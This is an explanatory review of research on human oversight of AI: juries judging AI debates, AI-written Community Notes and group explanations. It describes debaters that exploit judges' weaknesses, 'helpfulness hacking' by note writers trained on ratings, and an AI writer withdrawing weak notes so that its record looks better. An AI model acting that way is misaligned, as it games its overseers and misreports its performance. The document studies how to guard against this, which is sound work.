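Organisers can also restrict how debaters argue, as Kenton and colleagues did with their word limit, or train judges to check claims against the record. The first remedy Irving and colleagues suggested for biased judges was a majority vote among several of them, but voting amplifies any bias that the judges share. If rhetoric in an evenly balanced case raised each judge's chance of choosing one side from 50% to 58.6%, the chance that a majority of seven independent judges chose that side would rise from 50% to 68%.

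## Do panels judge AI debates better than single judges?

In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested majority voting as a remedy for biased judges, but in the debate experiments that followed, each verdict came from one person or one model. Those experiments do not show whether several people who read the same debate would do better than one.

The answer bears on AISI's open questions about pooling people's ratings, weighting them by confidence and letting people talk before they rate. To weight by confidence, developers who train models on ratings could count a rater's unsure choices less than their confident ones, or give less weight to all the ratings from someone whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, offers money for research on these questions.

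According to UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, both the institute's own safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error, meaning mistakes that follow patterns, as a weak point. A judge's random mistake makes an honest debater lose one debate, but a mistake that judges make regularly is worse because a debater trained to win can learn to provoke it.

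In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce *judge hacking*, in which a debater wins by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. Suppose a misleading style of argument works on one judge in five. If the only judge is susceptible, the debater can win with it every time. If seven judges decide by majority and their weaknesses are unrelated, it will win about 3% of the time. This protection disappears if the judges share the weakness, and Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict that enlarging such a jury won't help. They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should talk to each other, and whether some could be AI models.

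Carro, Mester and colleagues addressed all four questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2026.

### Ten technologies and 507 judges

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 English speakers online and kept the responses of 507 (the detailed results cover 493). The questions came from ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes, and mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things. Each subject had ten questions, each with one true and one false answer.

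Participants first stated a general belief about the subject, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Then they answered a specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Roughly half started with the true general belief, partly because the researchers randomly removed people from the larger side.

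Each participant then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and didn't know what the judge believed. They wrote each round's arguments at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. In the first round of the aircraft debate, one pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." After the debate, participants answered the same question again. The researchers had told them not to look anything up.

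In the most successful earlier debates, the AIs could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Here the debaters' advantage was that they knew more and argued better, which is closer to the benefits panel's situation. But the software didn't verify any quotations or facts, and no specialist had checked the researchers' true and false answers.

People in one of the three other groups questioned a single consultant, who argued for an assigned answer. People in another read a debate and then discussed it in an online chat with a few other participants. Those in the third read a debate and then chatted with two AI models.

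### What happened to accuracy

| Procedure | Unit scored | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
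| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The single judges' gain of 16 points was statistically significant, but it probably exaggerates the effect of debate. Those 92 people happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely even if they had just guessed again. People in the two discussion groups also read a debate and answered alone before their discussion, and they started closer to 50%. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after they read a debate, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched to the wrong one. This gain is smaller, but it is stronger evidence that the debates helped.

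Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did, but their accuracy fell slightly. This result is more relevant to the benefits panel than the debate result, because the panel hears only from the system that recommended the refusal.

In another version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. They may have learned something about the subject, but the result was too close to chance to be sure.

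### Thirteen changes of mind

The discussion groups had two to four participants and a coordinator, who was one of the researchers. The coordinator posted neutral prompts, encouraged everyone to take part, and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Participants did not have to agree, and each gave a final answer afterward.

Only 13 of the 127 people changed their answer, six to the right one and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, so talking mainly made people feel more certain of what they already thought.

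It's not surprising that discussion added so little. Everyone in a group had read the same debate, nobody could look anything up, and each person had already committed to an answer twice. Someone who remembered Concorde could have settled the aircraft question for the others, but few of the other subjects are things people are likely to have seen for themselves. The experiment doesn't test discussion in a group that has documents that could settle the question, as the benefits panel would if it had the payroll record and the rules.

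Talking to AI models did no better. In these chats, one person saw short arguments from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each assigned to a different side, and then replied. Participants didn't know whether their partners were people or AI models. Their accuracy rose by three points during the chat, well within what chance could produce, and they ended up less accurate than the people who had talked to other people. But they had also started out less accurate, so this doesn't show that people make better partners. Because the models were assigned sides, the chat was also more like a second debate than a meeting of jurors who had each made up their own mind.

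### How much did voting add?

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any panel procedure, and the table seems to support them. They simulated the votes: they took people from three of the experiments who had read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and worked out what each group would have decided. This is a legitimate way to study voting, since voters who never talk don't need to meet, but it means that the voting and single-judge results come partly from the same answers.

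The 19-point rise compares the groups' votes after the debate with the same groups' votes before it. It therefore combines the effect of the debate with the effect of voting, and is not a 19-point lead over single judges.

Most of the groups' gain came from the debate, and the majority vote magnified it. The 216 people in these groups improved individually by 13 points. When people are right about half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three gains about one and a half points for each point its members gain. Independent voters would therefore have gained about 19 points as groups, and these groups gained 19.4.

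The result is the same for final accuracy. People who read a debate on the question they answered were right 58.6% of the time on average. Three independent voters, each with that accuracy, would be right 62.8% of the time by majority vote. The observed majority accuracy was 62.5%, so voting seems to have added about four percentage points over asking one person.

That is encouraging for panels, because people who read the same explanation could easily have made the same mistakes. Perhaps hearing both sides left different people with different doubts. But 72 groups are far too few to show that voting helped. The margin of error on 62.5% is about 11 points either way, so voting may have added nothing. Reliably testing for a four-point advantage would require more than 2,000 single verdicts and as many group verdicts.

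If the errors really were independent, seven such voters would reach 68%. Nobody has checked this with people.

The comparison between voting and discussion is even less reliable. The table compares the accuracy of three-person groups that voted with that of individuals who had taken part in a chat. Yet even before any discussion, the people in the discussion condition were right 63.0% of the time, slightly more often than the majority-vote groups. A fair test would have the same groups vote, talk, and vote again.

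### Two extra groups

Confidence-weighted voting did best, with 47 of the 72 groups right, compared with 45 under simple majority. It had the same two-group lead before the debate, so its advantage didn't grow when people had more to base their confidence on.

With three voters, weighting votes by confidence changes the verdict only when one person is more confident than the other two combined, for example 90 against 40 and 45. The woman who remembers the sick-pay rule might outvote the other two this way, but not if they had adopted the system's 95% confidence.

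Each participant judged only one debate, so the researchers couldn't learn whose confidence deserved more weight. Testing this second kind of weighting from AISI's agenda would require each person to judge many cases with known answers.

More confident judgements were more often right. Of the debate judgements that Carro and colleagues examined, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those at 85 or above. But only 27.6% of the judgements reached 85. An authority that used that threshold would send nearly three-quarters of its cases to an official and still get a quarter of the others wrong.

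An authority that uses confidence ratings should record them before members talk. Discussion made people more confident but no more accurate, so a wrong judgement that fell below the 85 threshold beforehand could pass it afterwards.

### Panels that start out wrong

The average for voting combines two kinds of group with very different results. In half of the 72 groups, most members had started with the true general belief, and 83% of these groups voted for the right answer after the debate. In the other half, most members had started with the false belief, and only 42% of the groups voted for the right answer. That was up from 19%, but the majority vote was still usually wrong.

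Accuracy differed less by starting belief among single judges than among panels. Of all the people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 70% of those who began with the true general belief ended up right, compared with 44% of those who began with the false one. Voting helped panels in which most members had started with the true belief and made no difference to the others, much as Condorcet's theorem would predict.

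This matters because the researchers balanced the two sides, which may not be balanced in real life. If 70% of the public held the false belief, a panel of three drawn at random would have a misinformed majority 78% of the time. If both kinds of panel performed as they did in the experiment, voting would then be right about 51% of the time and a single judge about 52%, so voting would no longer have an advantage.

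These results may also not apply to overreliance. In all ten subjects, the technology or discovery was real, and the false belief was that it didn't exist or wasn't possible. People who were wrong had therefore been too sceptical, and the debates corrected them by convincing them that it was real. A panel that accepts a persuasive error is instead too trusting. Debate may correct that just as well, but these questions didn't test it.

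### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgements from AI models. For the panels, they gave each model judge a true or false general belief in its instructions. They split these beliefs two to one on panels of three and four to three on panels of seven, so one judge's belief decided which side had the majority. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels drew on five models from three developers, and each judge also had an invented demographic profile.

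Larger panels were not reliably better. Accuracy rose from 53.8% with three judges to 56.3% with seven under majority voting, and from 55.3% to 62.1% under confidence-weighted voting, but neither difference was statistically significant. The second increase is especially misleading because the seven-judge panels had already scored 63.1% before the debate.

Other model panels have done little better. *SLMJury* (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct. The best of its ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single judge. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. When the models discussed their verdicts, no group did better than its strongest member working alone.

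Requiring agreement made the uniform panels in Carro and colleagues' study less accurate. After the debate, a majority of the judges had the right answer in 49.0% of panels, but after they discussed it and had to agree, 44.0% of panels were right. Most of the decline was in panels that started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Some of that decline may come from the scoring, which counted a panel as wrong if it couldn't agree. About 16 of the 386 panels (4.1%) couldn't agree, and the number of correct panels fell by 19. Deadlocks could therefore account for most of the decline, although some of those panels may have had a wrong majority. An authority that sent deadlocks to an official wouldn't have to count them as errors.

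However, judges did face pressure to conform. In uniform panels of three that didn't have to agree, judges who were outvoted after the debate switched sides 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of the outvoted judges switched.

Outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up in 26% of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in 18%. In uniform panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. The gap in the smaller panels could be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if discussion favoured the truth.

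Mixed panels of seven showed the opposite pattern. Outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up only 11% of the time, and those with the wrong answer corrected it 28% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This is the study's best evidence for diverse juries, but half of that gain only made up for the effect of reading the debate, which had lowered the mixed panels' accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%.

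It's also unclear which kind of diversity helped, since the judges differed in both model and invented profile. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, so counting the judges' separate votes might have worked as well as having them talk.

### Why people may behave differently

The model judges held assigned beliefs. Without instructions to hold them, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before the debate, so its mistakes in the panel experiments mostly came from playing an assigned role. Its instructions were to keep to its assigned perspective but also to change its mind for good reasons. A model judge that switches sides may be following the second instruction instead of the first, unlike a person who has heard a better argument.

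The debates also affected human and AI judges differently. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who judged alone and started with the false general belief, but fell from 13% to 8% among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the false belief. Some other models did improve. If debate moves people towards the truth and the Claude copies towards whatever they were told to believe, panels of each would start their discussions with very different views.

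A uniform panel of models is more uniform than any group of people could be. Seven members of the public who share a prejudice still have different jobs, memories and levels of patience, so a lay panel would probably do less badly than uniform panels of models have. The success of mixed panels doesn't directly apply to people either, because a mixture of models from different developers has no obvious human equivalent.

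Conformity is the finding most likely to carry over from models to people, since people also gave way to majorities in Asch's experiments. Yet it barely appeared in the human chats here, where few people changed their minds. The participants were anonymous, had only a few minutes and didn't have to agree. A panel that meets in person and must return one verdict would put more pressure on its members.

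### Debaters that learn from the jury

The jury proposal is meant for debaters that learn to exploit their judges. These results come from debaters that argued for fixed answers and were not trained on the verdicts, so they concern ordinary persuasion by a capable model. Voudouris, Witte and Akata think the crucial case is the worst one, in which a debater can search for whatever claim the judges are most likely to get wrong.

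Testing whether a jury is harder to fool than a single judge would mean training one debater against a single judge and another against a jury, then comparing how often each won with false answers. This would take many human verdicts. If the same seven people judged every debate, the debater could learn the habits of the four easiest to persuade. Drawing new jurors each time would prevent this, but the debater could still learn whatever persuades most people in the pool.

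## Can large crowds check explanations written by AI?

Thousands of volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) already rate text written by AI. In the platform's Community Notes programme, contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Only notes with good enough ratings appear publicly under the post. AI systems have also been able to write notes since 2025, but only people can rate them.

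A note claims that a post is misleading and explains why, so its raters have much the same job as the benefits panel. Unlike the panel, they judge separately, choose which notes to rate and can look things up.

### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

The best-known evidence for this approach is a 2021 study by Allen, Arechar, Pennycook and Rand, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged, and 1,128 Americans rated the same articles after reading only the headline and opening. The average rating of a small crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as closely as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other. This was a modest standard because the fact-checkers often disagreed.

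Crowds find fresh news harder to judge. In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel and colleagues had lay people and professionals judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. However the researchers combined the lay ratings, they were not as good as the professionals' ratings. The crowd did best when the researchers counted only the ratings of people who knew a lot about politics.

Volunteers on X are more likely to challenge posts from the other political side and to rate their own side's notes as helpful, according to research reviewed in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). X's scoring method is designed to correct for this.

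### How a note gets through

The method predicts how each person will rate each note, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and iᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for people who usually rate generously. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint score, fᵤ and fₙ. The product of these scores is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note after accounting for generosity and viewpoint.

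A computer finds the values that best fit everyone's ratings, without anyone labelling the raters as left-wing or right-wing. The raters' viewpoint scores still align closely with politics, according to Li and Bakker (2026) in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The fitting procedure penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for the note term as for the viewpoint scores. As a result, when shared viewpoint could explain the praise for a note, the procedure attributes little of that praise to the note term.

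To appear on X, a note needs a term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). It must also pass further checks. Since November 2025, a second scoring model has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings.

Suppose 40 people rate a note. Each has a viewpoint score of +1 or −1, the general average is 0.3, and nobody is unusually generous or harsh. With those values fixed and the penalties that Laprevotte reports, three possible sets of ratings give these results:

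| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note term | Note's viewpoint score | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 helpful, all from one side | 100% | 0.11 | 0.56 | No |
| 32 helpful from one side, 8 not helpful from the other | 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 | No |
| 16 helpful and 4 not helpful from each side | 80% | 0.41 | 0.00 | Yes |

All three notes would win a majority vote. Every rater found the first note helpful. Its ratings are 0.7 above the general average, but viewpoint accounts for 0.56 of that 0.7. The other two notes have the same number of helpful ratings, but only the one with support from both sides passes.

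The penalty also keeps a note's term low when few people have rated it. In this example, a note with ten helpful ratings split evenly between the sides would have a term of 0.37, and it would need twelve to reach 0.40.

### AI joins the writers

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), researchers from X and several universities argued that both people and AI should write notes, but only people should rate them. They thought trust in the programme depends on who rates the notes, not who writes them. They expected AI to be faster and cover more posts, and people to do better on breaking news and niche subjects.

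X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

The largest AI writer belongs to SpaceXAI, whose Community Notes staff describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, while using 22% of ratings. On posts where another writer also wrote a note, the SpaceXAI writer's note came first 60% of the time.

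Notes do little to limit a post's spread if they appear late. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes cut reposts by about half when they appeared within 12 hours, but by less than 10% when they appeared after about 48 hours.

It is harder to say whether AI notes are better. The think tank R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared in the seven months to March 2026, more than double the rate for human notes. But AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including ones that hardly anyone will see or rate.

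Li and Bakker avoided much of this problem in a field test by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes using 108,169 ratings.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared on X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Favourable raters who chose "good sources" | 58.2% | 51.2% |
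| Critical raters who chose "note not needed" | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critical raters who chose "incorrect" | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Fewer of the AI notes than of the human notes appeared, but the comparison favoured the human notes. On posts with both kinds, the human note came first 66% of the time and so had longer to collect ratings. At that time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Individual ratings were higher for the AI notes. Politically moderate raters scored them about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was smaller among people with stronger views, especially on the right.

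The difference was small for people who rated both kinds of note on the same post. They gave the two notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

None of these figures measures accuracy. The closest measure in the table is the "incorrect" tag, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Medical professionals judged 98% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, according to Laprevotte, but that study appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined. It also covered only one subject, on which good sources are easy to find.

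### When both sides are wrong

Requiring agreement between opposing sides removes politics as an important source of correlated errors, but not the mistakes people make regardless of their politics. Suppose X's method scored the explanation of the benefit refusal, and 20 raters from each side overlooked the sick pay and found the explanation helpful. With the same values as before, the explanation would get a note term of 0.57, well above the threshold. An accurate note that one side dislikes could still fail, like the second note in the table.

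Researchers can't easily check how often either happens. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), Goyal, Arora and Goel point out that a note's quality has no agreed true value, and that anyone who tried to assign one would face criticism from at least one political camp.

X has also given contributors a reason to agree. Since September 2022, their ratings have had to match the programme's eventual verdicts often enough before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Among 1,202 people active both before and after it, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

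Those raters may have become fairer, or they may have started guessing what the majority would say. Alimohammadi and colleagues favour the second interpretation, partly because established users shifted more than new ones. However, Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so the rule wasn't the only change that autumn.

One possible remedy, proposed by Goyal and colleagues, is to give more influence to people whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, track the quality estimates that come from everyone's ratings. In their tests, this reached the same accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings, but they measured accuracy as closeness to the crowd's eventual estimate. If most of the crowd had missed the sick pay, the woman who noticed it could lose influence even though she was right.

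Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead favour raters who are consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority. This would better protect reliable dissenters, but it could also favour raters who are consistently wrong.

### Notes written to please raters

Li and colleagues warned in their original proposal that an AI that learns to maximise helpfulness ratings could learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that aren't true. They call this "helpfulness hacking". It is the same problem as a debater learning to exploit its judge, except that the judge here is a large crowd.

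They nonetheless propose training AI writers on the crowd's ratings. A second model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, calculate the note term those ratings would produce, and use it as the reward. They also suggest rewarding originality so that the writer doesn't just produce bland notes that offend nobody, though an original note can still be false.

SpaceXAI's writer uses a model trained on what people found helpful, and a second model rejects drafts that raters probably wouldn't like. If a persuasive error appeals to raters as much as an accurate note does, the second model will let it through. A separate filter compares drafts about images and videos with screenshots of the sources they cite. This is a better safeguard against errors because it checks whether the source supports the claim.

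Li and Bakker's results suggest that raters respond to both substance and style. Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources, which were somewhat more reliable on average, according to independent ratings of news outlets. They were also less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased. A neutral tone is pleasant to read, but it doesn't show that an explanation is sound, since the benefit refusal had a neutral tone too.

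Li and colleagues suggest helping raters who might miss a flaw by having one AI attack a note and another defend it. Debate has helped lay judges in some experiments, though mostly when the AIs could quote evidence that the judges couldn't otherwise see.

Since February 2026, X has tried a simpler process for some posts, in which an AI drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Feedback raised the notes' helpfulness ratings, and suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim raised them most. The AI was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context.

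This would suit the woman who remembers the sick-pay rule. She could write that sick pay counts, and the AI could correct the explanation in its next version. But these jointly written notes appeared less often than notes written by people or AI alone. De and colleagues say a key reason is that the joint notes received too few ratings.

### More notes than people can rate

Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X showed 91,670 of them, or 11%. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that missed the main method's 0.40 threshold but passed all its other checks. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them in the same way. But among the older notes in this group, 69% received no further ratings from established raters after three days.

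The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, seriously doubts that community notes can do much about harmful misinformation, partly because few notes appear and they take a long time to do so.

AI writers could make the shortage worse, since they can produce notes far faster than people can rate them. X's main defence is a daily quota based on each AI writer's score, which is the share of its notes that appear minus the share that raters reject. A writer with a score of 10% can normally submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. New AI writers must also pass automated quality checks on 50 notes before people see any of their notes.

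SpaceXAI's writer also withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but an accurate note could disappear because its first few readers disliked it. Withdrawals also make the writer's record look better, because many weak notes disappear before raters can formally reject them. They could have the same effect on any measure that counts only notes with a verdict, such as the one R Street used to find success rates of 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

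Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had notes only from AI, and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, but people may also be losing interest in writing notes. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* found that contributors were 5% more likely to write another note if their first one appeared. If AI notes crowd out beginners, fewer people may stay in the programme, which needs them to rate notes even if it no longer needs them to write any.

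Lowering the threshold for publishing notes would make better use of the ratings people do give. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its evidence is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes X has already shown. Applied to past data alongside X's method, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. Randomly selected raters liked these added notes about as much as the notes that only X's method had published, but less than the full set of notes X had published.

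The drawback is that it could take fewer dishonest raters to get a note published. In simulated attacks, five established accounts working together got 17.7% of their chosen notes published under the combined system, compared with 4.0% under X's current system. AI systems aren't allowed to rate notes, but someone could use AI to run accounts that appear human. Li and colleagues therefore want platforms to verify that each rating account belongs to a different person, while protecting contributors' privacy.

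## How should an AI present its reasoning to a group?

Contributors on X mostly work alone, rating finished notes. Seven people in a room could also question the AI, divide up the reading or ask for the opposing argument. Researchers have tested few of these options on groups. Even for a simple format such as the counterfactual ("she would have qualified with two more insured weeks"), *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that earlier work dealt almost exclusively with individual users.

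### Thirty-six answers on paper

In the closest study, *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people with no expertise in AI explanations of a system that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment. Austria's public employment agency commissioned the system but never put it into live use. Twelve participants worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups of three to five.

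The explanation consisted of 36 questions and answers, each on its own sheet of paper. They covered the system's data, its technical details, how counsellors would use it, and its context, such as who was responsible for it. Participants started with an overview and the basic sheets and could ask for more detailed ones. They answered four multiple-choice questions about a fictional job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal. Each group then had ten minutes to decide whether the agency should use the system.

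People working alone averaged 3.2 correct answers out of four, and group members averaged 2.2. One group, made up mostly of job trainers, got everything right. Without that group, group members averaged 1.8, barely better than the score of about 1.7 expected from guessing.

This doesn't prove that groups understand less, because eleven of the twelve people who worked alone had been to university, compared with about half of the group members, and they had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15. But the people who worked alone also read differently. Many went through a whole category at once and calculated the job-seeker's exact score, which no group did. One group tried to calculate it, but the basic sheet gave only rough weights for each factor, and the exact weights were on a more detailed sheet. A simplified summary of the benefit file could leave out the sick pay in the same way.

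Groups were better at interpreting what they read. Members explained sheets to each other, passed the numerical ones to whoever was good with numbers, and found arguments for and against the system. In one group, a member noticed from the weights that the system favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. Three of the four members, including the one who noticed, switched from supporting the system to opposing it. Schmude and colleagues wonder what would have happened if such an influential member had argued for the system instead.

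Another group voted for the system even though two of its four members had doubts. One agreed "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution".

Schmude and colleagues recommend letting people choose what to read, offering several levels of detail, and covering all four categories. For people the system would affect, they recommend using simple language, balancing text and pictures, and involving them in the design. The job-seekers in the study had the most trouble with the sheets, and one compared them to letters from a court. The researchers also suggest giving people time both alone and in a group, and designing explanations to support discussion.

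The most useful advice for the benefits panel is to combine the two settings, because this would give members time to read closely before they talk. But the study was small and mainly qualitative, and no participant had to catch a wrong AI output.

### An AI that argues against the AI

In the earlier reoffending study, groups followed an algorithm's mistakes more often than individuals did. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a possible remedy on a similar task. In the study, 350 people in 120 groups of two or three judged eight defendants per group. Each member made a private prediction, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and then voted again. The majority vote became the group's decision.

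In four of the five conditions, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate. It opposed either the group's initial majority or the AI's prediction, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied to members throughout.

Of the four chatbot versions, only the one that opposed the AI and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no chatbot. The gain was probably no more than about seven percentage points. It was also only just significant (p = .047), and with four versions tested, one such result could easily be luck. The benefits authority would want a chatbot to reduce how often groups accept the AI's wrong predictions, but no version did so significantly.

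Groups with this chatbot wrote about 200 more words than groups without one. Their members rated their teammates' information less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4) and rated their own performance lowest of the five conditions, although it was the best. An authority that chose a procedure based on how well participants thought it had gone might therefore reject the most accurate one.

The chatbot sometimes helped by correcting a misread detail in the file, such as a defendant's age, but at other times it repeated itself until people ignored it. A devil's advocate that always opposes the AI would object to sound recommendations too, so panel members can't treat an objection alone as evidence of a mistake and have to check its reasons.

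### Three advisers or five

An authority might instead ask several AI systems for their opinions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this on 348 people working alone. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered first, then saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time.

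On two of the three tasks, people were about three or four percentage points more accurate with three advisers than with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five advisers split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate.

The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the majority of three advisers switched to its answer.

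| Task | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two against one, majority right | Two against one, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

One dissenting AI adviser made people much less likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, so Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority opinions. But the dissenter also made people less likely to accept a correction. Depending on the task, switching to a wrong majority fell by 33 to 39 percentage points, and switching to a right one by 22 to 44. People switched to right and wrong majorities at similar rates with or without a dissenter. The dissenting AI seems to have made them more cautious without making them much better at telling who was right.

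Following unanimous advisers was still sensible on average, because they were right more often. But three systems might all leave out the sick pay for the same reason, and the benefits panel would then find the refusal especially hard to resist.

### Answering before the AI does

Asking members to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation has better support than most other design choices, though the evidence comes mostly from individuals rather than groups. *Beyond AI advice* reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. People who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI disagreed, but people who had the wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time. Committing first seems to protect people from bad advice, but it also makes them slow to accept good advice.

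The paper's alternative is the hybrid confirmation tree described earlier, in which a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks ties. This was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI. The method also needs a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An authority mainly worried that the AI's errors will persuade members would do better to show them the AI's argument after they have answered, so that they can look for flaws in it.

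The evidence from groups is less direct. In both Natali and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment and the devil's-advocate experiment, everyone answered privately first, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of private answers on a group.

### The case against

The panel should probably also see an argument against the recommendation. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments for both options did better when the AI's guess was wrong, though this finding was exploratory. Full debates between AIs have helped lay judges most with texts the judges couldn't see, so the gain is likely to be smaller for a short benefit file.

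It seems better to argue against the AI's recommendation than against the majority view. Groups in the devil's-advocate experiment were slightly more accurate when the chatbot challenged the recommendation, although the difference could be due to chance (p = .064). Challenging the recommendation also avoids singling out members who have already voted.

### Claims that members can check

An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes mistakes easier to find. For the benefit claim, the system could account for all 52 weeks of the past year: 24 weeks that it counted, three weeks of sick pay that it excluded, and 25 weeks without insured work or sick pay. Each number would link to the payroll record and the relevant rule. Anyone could then ask why the three weeks of sick pay didn't count.

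Researchers have tried to train models to write answers that are easy to check. In *prover-verifier games*, one model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) can judge. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tested this on grade-school maths problems and found that a model trained to be checkable gave fewer correct answers than one trained only to be correct. This loss of accuracy is known as the *legibility tax*.

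In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train one model to find correct answers. They then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the first model's solutions, without changing the answers, in a form that is easy to check.

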